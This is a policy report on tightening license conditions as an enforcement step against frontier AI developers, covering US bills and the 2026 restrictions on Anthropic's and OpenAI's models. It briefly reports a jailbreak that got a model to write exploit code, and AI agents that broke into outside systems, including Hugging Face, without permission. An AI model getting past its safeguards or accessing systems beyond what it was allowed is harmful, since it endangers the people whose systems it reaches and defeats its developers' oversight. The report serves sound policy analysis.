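# Tightening License Conditions as an Enforcement Step Against AI Developers

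## What it means to tighten a license

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor, taking bank deposits or operating a casino. Most licenses carry conditions that the holder must obey to keep the license valid. A regulator tightens a license by adding conditions or making existing ones stricter while leaving the license in force. It may do this when it finds the holder in breach, or when it learns of a danger that nobody foresaw when it granted the license. Regulators of nuclear power, finance and gambling already tighten licenses. For frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, this is still a proposal in policy papers and in bills now before Congress.

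### Conditions, rules and penalties

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines a license broadly to include any permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". A law that required developers to obtain a certificate before a large training run would therefore create a license, whatever Congress called it. The Act also includes modifying or conditioning a license in its definition of licensing, and it classes the result as an order, which is a decision in a particular case, rather than a rule.

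A license condition binds only the company that holds the license, while a general rule typically binds everyone in a class, such as a rule that every developer above a certain size must report security incidents. (The Administrative Procedure Act also allows for rules of "particular applicability", but it treats a change to a license as an order.) A regulator that finds poor security at one company can thus act on that company without first writing a rule for its competitors, and can tailor the terms to the problem. The company, in turn, gets something specific to contest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally offers a hearing before an order takes effect, though its Enforcement Policy lets an order take effect immediately if safety requires it or the violation was willful.

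A fine penalizes a past breach and leaves the terms of the license unchanged. The UK Gambling Commission's *Indicative sanctions* (2025), a guide for officials deciding what to do after a license review, allows a fine only where the holder has breached a license condition. Suspension stops the licensed activity for a period so that the holder can put things right and resume, and the guide says this period should be as short as the case permits. Revocation ends the permission altogether and is reserved for cases where nothing else would protect consumers and maintain public confidence. The guide says officials should not revoke a license just to satisfy "public demand for blame and punishment".

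### The order of enforcement steps

Ranked by how much they take from the holder, the steps usually run like this:

| Step | What the regulator does | What the holder may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Records the failure | Everything, on the same terms |
| Fine | Takes money for a past breach | Everything, on the same terms |
| Tightened conditions | Adds or hardens terms | The licensed activity, within the new terms |
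| Suspension | Stops the activity for a time | Nothing that needs the license, until the suspension ends |
| Revocation | Ends the permission | Nothing that needs the license |

Tightening a license is a step between a fine and a suspension. It restricts what the holder can do next, unlike a fine, but lets the business keep running, unlike a suspension.

Published versions of the ladder disagree on where changed conditions belong. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), presents the best-known version, an "enforcement pyramid" that narrows from persuasion at its base through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and suspension to revocation. It has no step for changed conditions, but Ayres and Braithwaite present it as one example and expect the contents to vary from field to field. The Gambling Commission places changed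 conditions directly after warnings and before fines. It considers them most suitable where the license holder can remedy the fault and is unlikely to repeat it.

Part of the explanation is that conditions vary in severity, so a condition's place on the enforcement ladder depends on what it requires. Having to submit a monthly report costs a betting company less than most fines would. A ban on any training run larger than the last one could cause an AI developer to lose its place in the market, and a ban on all training would amount to a suspension.

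Fines and conditions also serve different purposes, so a regulator often has no reason to try one before the other. Section 117 of the *Gambling Act 2005* simply lists the Commission's options after a review (warn, add or amend a condition, suspend, revoke, impose a penalty), and according to the Commission's guide, it may combine them. The NRC can likewise issue an order instead of a civil penalty, or in addition to one, for violations in the top three of its four severity levels. NRC (2026), the notice of the policy revision that took effect on February 27, 2026, lists no change to the agency's approach to orders. An AI regulator with similar powers could fine a developer for allowing thieves to copy a model and, on the same day, require stricter security for its remaining models.

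A regulator may also tighten a license when there is no breach to punish and a fine would make no sense. The NRC can demand measures beyond its existing regulations when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is much more likely than previously thought. This power could matter a good deal for AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, both during development and after release. A developer could follow every term of its license and still end up with a model that the terms did not anticipate. If the danger is grave enough, a regulator may skip the intermediate steps and suspend the license, as the Gambling Commission can do on the day it opens a review.

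In practice, most cases end with the milder sanctions. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated actions, which are those taken over more serious violations, in 2025. Of these, 56 were notices of violation without a penalty, 12 were notices with one, and three were other outcomes, including orders. The proposed penalties totaled $203,400, and none fell on a reactor operator. For 2024, the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* gives 73 escalated actions, including three confirmatory orders, which make binding what a licensee has already agreed to do. Formal orders are therefore rare, even at an agency that has long had the power to issue them. We can't tell from the counts alone whether this is because the threat of an order works or because the agency is reluctant to issue one. In either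 case, Ayres and Braithwaite give a reason to want intermediate steps, which is that a regulator whose only serious sanction is drastic will seldom be able to use it.

### How a developer builds a frontier model

A license condition could apply at different points as a model moves from the data center to the user. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides this process into three stages: acquiring and setting up hardware, training, and deployment.

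The hardware is a cluster of specialized chips wired together to work on one job. Some developers own their clusters, but many rent them from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so a second company often knows roughly how much computing a developer is using.

Training starts with a very large set of random numbers, called weights. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The training software compares each prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and can test them before it ends. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, carry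 out longer tasks and refuse certain requests.

Testing overlaps with all of this. Staff and outside specialists measure what the model can do. They also red-team it, which means they try to make it misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a weapon. These tests are imperfect. Smith described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as being in its infancy, and noted that even leading developers were still finding abilities and safety problems in models they had already released.

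Release can happen in stages. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers often use a model internally and test it on a small scale well before the public sees it, and that some models may never go on general sale. A developer that releases a model widely has two main options. It can run the model on servers it controls and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it monitor how people use the model, change it, or switch it off. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download, copy and alter them. In both cases, the model's abilities may keep growing after release as users find better prompts, train it further on specialist data, or connect it to tools such as search engines.

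### The company, the training run and the release

An AI license could apply at different points in this process. Smith describes several designs: a single license that a developer obtains before starting and keeps by meeting requirements throughout, separate licenses for separate stages, or a license for deployment alone, which requires the developer to show that it trained the model safely. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licenses for development and for deployment, and note that either could cover the activity or the entity that carries it out. How far a mid-license change reaches depends on whether the license covers the company, a single training run, or the release of a model.

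Suppose a developer holds a company license, and inspectors find that hundreds of its employees can copy model weights without anyone noticing. The regulator could add a term requiring two senior staff to approve every access to the weights. The term would cover all the company's models, including those it has not begun to train.

A license for a training run is narrower. Suppose a developer has permission for one run up to a stated amount of compute, and a checkpoint halfway through is far better at breaking into computer systems than the developer had forecast. The regulator could lower the compute limit for the rest of the run, or require new tests before each further tenth of the run. The developer's other projects would carry on as before. But if the regulator needs months to change the terms, the run may have finished by then. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important attribute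 an AI regulator can have, which seems right for this type of license.

Tightening a release license changes who can use a finished model and how. If users of a public chatbot found a reliable way around its refusals on biological weapons, the regulator could restrict the relevant functions to vetted laboratories until the developer had fixed the fault. The developer would keep the weights on its servers, and its own staff could still use them.

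The main argument against licensing release alone is that thieves can steal a model before the public sees it, and a model in internal use can already have large effects. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest development licenses as a possible complement to deployment licenses. They compare deployment licensing to the approval of medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They compare development licensing to the United States' rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions. They think licensing of any kind is justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate, and they warn that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

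Companies other than the developer could also hold licenses. Smith sketches an arrangement in which Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model in them, then apply for another to offer the finished model to customers. A regulator could then enforce a limit on training through both the developer's license terms and the data center operator's.

### Safeguards, caps and outside testing

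The conditions that a regulator might add fall into three broad kinds.

*Added safeguards* are protections that the developer must put in place while it continues its work. Smith lists several that could serve as license terms: controls on who can access a model, programs to detect disloyal insiders, hardware-level protection for the weights, and monitoring of users' inputs and the model's outputs. The security measures start to apply during training, when there is first something worth stealing. User monitoring starts at release and works only while the developer runs the model itself. The developer cannot monitor use of the weights once they are public, so a monitoring condition must be imposed before publication to have any effect.

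*Caps* limit what the developer may build or use. A compute cap limits the amount of training compute, per run or over a period, and applies before the run begins, when the developer is booking its chips. A regulator can set one without knowing what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough guide to ability because, as Anderljung and colleagues note, better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. A capability cap forbids the developer to further train, use or release a model whose measured performance passes a stated level. It takes effect only when someone runs the test, and its reliability depends on how well the test measures the model's ability.

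*Mandatory outside testing* requires the developer to let independent specialists examine its models. Smith wants licenses to depend on verified evaluations at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards. Testing by itself restrains the developer very little beyond the delay it causes, but it gives the regulator facts that do not come from the company under investigation. A capability cap would be hard to trust without it. One order could contain all three kinds of condition. After a theft of model weights, for example, a regulator might require new access controls within thirty days and forbid any training run larger than the last one until an outside team has tried to break in and failed.

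## Powers to change a developer's terms in AI proposals and bills

No federal agency can tighten a frontier developer's license today, because no federal law requires a developer to have one. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Powers to change a developer's terms therefore exist only in policy papers and in bills that Congress had not passed by December 1, 2026.

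### Early licensing proposals

The first proposals went into more detail on how a developer gets permission than on how a regulator changes the terms later. Anderljung and colleagues weighed which activities should need a license, but did not draft a license. *Certified Safe* (2024), a schematic for approving only the largest AI projects, centers on requiring approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring after release. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a three-tier license covering training, computing facilities and applications.

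Smith's design comes closer to a mid-license change, because the license depends on regular evaluations. A bad result would put the license in doubt. A statute would still have to specify whether the regulator could rewrite the terms or only withdraw the license. A regulator that could only withdraw it would have the kind of drastic sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite thought officials would seldom use.

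Bills in Congress have also proposed approval schemes. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill (S. 5616), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A later bill, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would put the Department of Energy in charge of pre-market approval. Its initial scheme would be a trial, and within 360 days of enactment the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent framework to Congress based on the program's test results.

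### The proposals of 2026

The most detailed current text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows its referral to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

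Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill, and she published an outline of her changes on November 19. Obernolte had not signed on to them when Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) came out. The roundup cites Politico's reporting that she may go ahead without him.

Three other proposals would give the federal government different powers over AI developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, and it was in the Homeland Security Committee as of November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would require the National Security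 Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. She released it as a framework on October 1 and, despite its name, has not introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

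| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | What they may restrict | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | All or part of its development, deployment or internal use | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| Trahan's outline | Federal officials | A developer fails to reduce risk adequately | They may order specific corrections | Open until bill text appears | Open until bill text appears |
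| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A system can cause catastrophic harm | The system's operation, from a slowdown to a shutdown | No limit in Broadband Breakfast's account | None in that account |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce regulations | Dangerous capabilities, found before release or after a substantial modification | Deployment | Review takes 30 days, with a possible 30 more | None in MeriTalk's account |
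| National AI Charter Act | Congress or a new charter authority; inspectors for shutdowns | The company meets the charter's terms; a high-risk system proves safe | The right to operate, the release of a system, or its continued running | Charters last 10 years | None in Broadband Breakfast's account |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, while the president will be a Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

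### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means present or impending.

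The power applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's heavier reporting and audit duties apply only to developers above certain levels of revenue and spending, but a company too small for those duties could still receive an emergency order.

An order comes in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary may act without notice but must give written reasons. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

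The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. If the developer asks on the tenth day, the decision might not come until the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot get more time by issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

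A final order lasts 90 days and requires a full written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

The bill gives the developer some protection at the hearing. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the hearing takes place inside the department that issued the order, possibly before an officer chosen by the Secretary. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a developer could spend up to 45 days under restrictions that no outside judge has examined. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.,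 which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order.

Every order must state the criteria for its own rescission and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how. The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those criteria or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

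Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. A single breach that continued through a 45-day order could cost $450 million. Willful violation is a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and joins the developer in the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud provider. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer cannot avoid the order by retraining the same system under a new name.

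Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from using other laws for that purpose, as critics say the Commerce Department did with its export control directive of June 2026.

### Emergency orders and corrective orders

Some orders under section 8 would closely resemble tightened license conditions, except in what the Secretary must find before issuing them. The Secretary can define a restriction by reference to "specified safeguards or security measures", so an order could bar a developer's staff from using a model until the company had installed stricter controls on access to the model's weights.

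Lax control over who can copy model weights, for example, is a serious fault and quite possibly a breach, since the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework that covers the security of their weights. But the Secretary could use section 8 only after finding a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. For an ordinary breach, the bill provides a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, which could hurt the developer but would not impose any new obligation on it.

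The bill comes closest to a corrective power in its rules for the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed outside assessor that recommends corrective actions. A developer has 14 days to describe its response. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate, which goes to the Commerce Department in a report due within 30 days of the original assessment.

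The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power for the department to order the corrections if the assessor thinks the response falls short. The department can demand another assessment, and the Attorney General can seek penalties or a court injunction to enforce the duties already in that part of the bill. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter for a possible emergency order within 72 hours. Short of such a risk, though, the department seems to have no way to impose a specific fix on one company. It could tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation, but this would require public notice and comment and would bind every large developer, including those that had done nothing wrong.

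Trahan's November outline would fill this gap by letting officials order specific corrections when a developer fails to reduce risk adequately. This power is much closer to tightening a license, though the developer would still not hold one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, list other changes: developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and would face disclosure and audit duties when they use AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

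Broadband Breakfast noted on November 26 that no bill text had followed the outline. The value of the new power depends heavily on that text, which will have to specify whether a hearing comes before the order, how long the order lasts and what counts as adequate safeguards. If it keeps the July bill's benchmark, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A company and a regulator could apply that test in good faith and reach opposite answers, because nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. An order based on a clear breach, such as a missed deadline for a security upgrade, would be much easier to defend.

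Emergency orders address danger, regardless of fault. A developer that has followed every rule can receive one if its model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone forecast. A developer can also break its safety commitments for months without coming near the threshold for an order. Because an order may take effect before any hearing, it makes sense for it to expire quickly and for the government to have to justify each renewal.

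These features make the order poorly suited to slow repairs. If a company needed a year to rebuild its internal security, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk again every 90 days to keep the order in force. The Secretary would also have to lift the order as soon as the immediate danger had passed, even if the careless habits that caused it remained. A corrective order could be based on the breach alone and stay in force until the developer had fixed the fault. It could usually wait for a hearing, because a few weeks' delay would do little harm.

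Section 8 orders must also name the models they cover. They can extend to descendants of those models, but it seems they cannot set a general cap on the size of a company's future training runs, as a company license could. There is probably a political obstacle too, because the Secretary must publish each final order along with a finding that a particular American company is exposing the public to an imminent catastrophe. Few officials will want to sign that unless they are very sure, and by then it might be too late for a milder order to work.

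Trahan's outline would also change what states can do. The July bill bars them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing includes outside checks on whether a developer has obtained an approval required for training or release, so the bill could well block a state licensing scheme. The November version would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state might then be able to license developers and tighten those licenses after a breach.

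### Slowdowns, pre-release reviews and charters

The AI Kill Switch Act is also an emergency measure, but it allows for less than a full shutdown. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a "graduated response framework" that runs from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. This would be useful for any kind of order, since a regulator gains little from ordering a slowdown that the developer cannot carry out. Developers would also have to report incidents within 15 days and preserve forensic records. Broadband Breakfast puts the ordinary maximum penalty at $2 million a day and the maximum for disobeying an emergency order at $20 million, twice the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

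The Kill Switch Act covers much less of a developer's work. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also be offered to third parties, and an incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing.

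It is therefore doubtful that the bill would cover the event its sponsors cite in support of it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The breach started during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does cover development and internal use, so it could apply to such a case, but only if the Secretary found a risk of harm on the scale the bill requires. A break-in that exposes poor containment without threatening lives or a billion dollars of property could fall outside both bills.

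Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own draft bill that relies only on court orders. This would put an outside judge in charge from the start, a protection that section 8 delays until there is a final order. But officials could not act on their own authority when a response is needed within hours.

Under the American AI Security Act, before first releasing a model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to deploy the model. The recommendations would therefore work like license conditions for that release, and the NSA could make them without an emergency or a breach.

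A developer that substantially modified a released model would have to go through the review again, and the NSA could then ask for more than it did the first time. But if outsiders discovered a new danger in a model the developer hadn't changed, that would not trigger another review. The bill also lets a developer deploy if the government fails to finish the review on time. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but an understaffed reviewer would lose its influence over the most demanding cases.

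Jayapal's charter is the only one of these proposals that would license the company itself. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal safety inspectors could directly order a shutdown.

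Broadband Breakfast's account describes no power to amend a charter between renewals, which come every ten years. If the eventual bill leaves the terms fixed for that long, the authority would have to choose between enforcing terms written for older systems and shutting systems down. Requiring Congress to approve the largest companies' charters would add to the problem, since any change to one might need a vote. Letting the authority change the terms after a hearing would solve both problems.

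### The case for and against licensing

Advocates of licensing argue mainly by analogy with other dangerous or systemically important industries. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who endorsed Jayapal's framework, is quoted in Broadband Breakfast comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must accept terms set in the public interest before they can open. She sees no reason to treat AI differently. Others want binding rules short of a license. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge calls for legal duties during development, before deployment and once a model is in widespread use. The last of these matters for mid-course changes, because a check made only before release cannot deal with what people discover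 afterwards.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the Kill Switch Act, makes a commercial argument for control systems. He compares them to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and says companies that can monitor and stop their systems will win customers in riskier markets. This may be true of some customers, but it gives companies a reason to have the controls, not to welcome officials' power over them. If the commercial benefit were large enough, developers would adopt the controls without a law.

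Critics worry most about cost and reach. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would avoid "one-size-fits-all mandates" by tying coverage to heavy AI spending, so that smaller innovators can build technology rather than deal with federal red tape. A charter requirement for every AI company, large or small, is open to this objection, especially because Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company". Other critics worry about industry influence. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. A licensing office would be an obvious target for such influence, and the firms with the most lawyers would find its requirements easiest to meet.

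Most of these objections are to requiring permission to enter the market. They are much weaker against a power to correct a company that has already broken a rule, because that power places no burden on firms that comply and can be limited to the very largest developers. Trahan's outline shows that Congress could create such a power without licensing anyone.

A license would still strengthen enforcement, because a licensed company that ignores a new condition risks losing its right to operate. Without a license requirement, a company that ignores a corrective order can keep operating while the government takes it to court, and may decide that the penalties are worth paying. The strength of the added deterrent depends on whether companies believe the regulator would revoke a leading AI developer's license.

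## Restrictions on AI developers in 2026 without a licensing law

Frontier developers have already faced restrictions after building or releasing a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Between July and September, both companies halted parts of their work after their AI agents accessed outside computer systems without permission. None of these restrictions was a license condition, since neither company held a license whose terms an official could change. They are still the best available evidence of how quickly a mid-course restriction can take effect, whom it affects, and how it ends when no statute sets the terms.

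### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

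Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, and that every other model it tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

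Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a license from his department before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

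The directive's terms did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and used export law to get a complete withdrawal. If officials did want to restrict only foreigners, they misjudged the order's effect, and a short conversation about what Anthropic could technically do would have revealed the problem. A license condition could go wrong in the same way if a regulator set its terms without asking whether the developer could carry them out.

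### Export control as a substitute for licensing

An export license is permission to send a controlled item abroad or share it with foreigners. It does not cover developing or running a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department imposed a new requirement to obtain an export license. Anthropic had no existing one for the department to amend.

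Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the Commerce Department send a single company a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license where there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching certain foreign military intelligence users. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned specific customers, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

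These powers probably do not extend to a chatbot. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill before Congress that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers think it lacks that power today.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under the regulations, sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and someone who types a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another system on huge numbers of its replies, a technique called distillation, but the regulations exempt compiled software from this rule even though a determined engineer can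 work back from it to the source code. The argument seems strong for ordinary users and much weaker for foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, filed the first reported court challenge on June 23, asking for the directive to be set aside. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later. Anthropic had complied on the day the letter arrived, so any legal weakness in the directive did not help the people who lost access before the withdrawal.

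### How access returned

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company says the center reached the same verdict on the old safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the new classifier removed a serious danger or mainly gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

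Access came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on an attached list, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios, which saw the letter, reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards. This order makes some sense, because the government could vet each organization that received Mythos 5, while anyone could use Fable 5.

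Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his letter: to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and a significant amount of computing power for government testing.

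These commitments come closer to license conditions than the original ban did. They apply to one company, cover its future releases, and carry the threat of another shutdown. But Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are still undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. So Anthropic can't be sure what would count as a breach, and its competitors can't tell what standard they would have to meet.

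### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction on the day that Commerce partly relented over Mythos 5. After OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for the government, officials asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to them. OpenAI said it agreed because this "short-term step" offered the strongest path to broader availability (Fortune, 2026). It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users.

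On July 8, the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The government had thus held back general release for 12 days without issuing a public order. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, and the think tank is certain that OpenAI noticed. That is plausible, though OpenAI has publicly mentioned only its wish to reach general release sooner.

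The preview also did much less damage than the directive. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a product they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost one they had already begun to build into their work. Regulators who can choose when to impose a restriction therefore have good reason to do so before release, although they can't do so for dangers discovered only afterwards.

### What Executive Order 14409 permits

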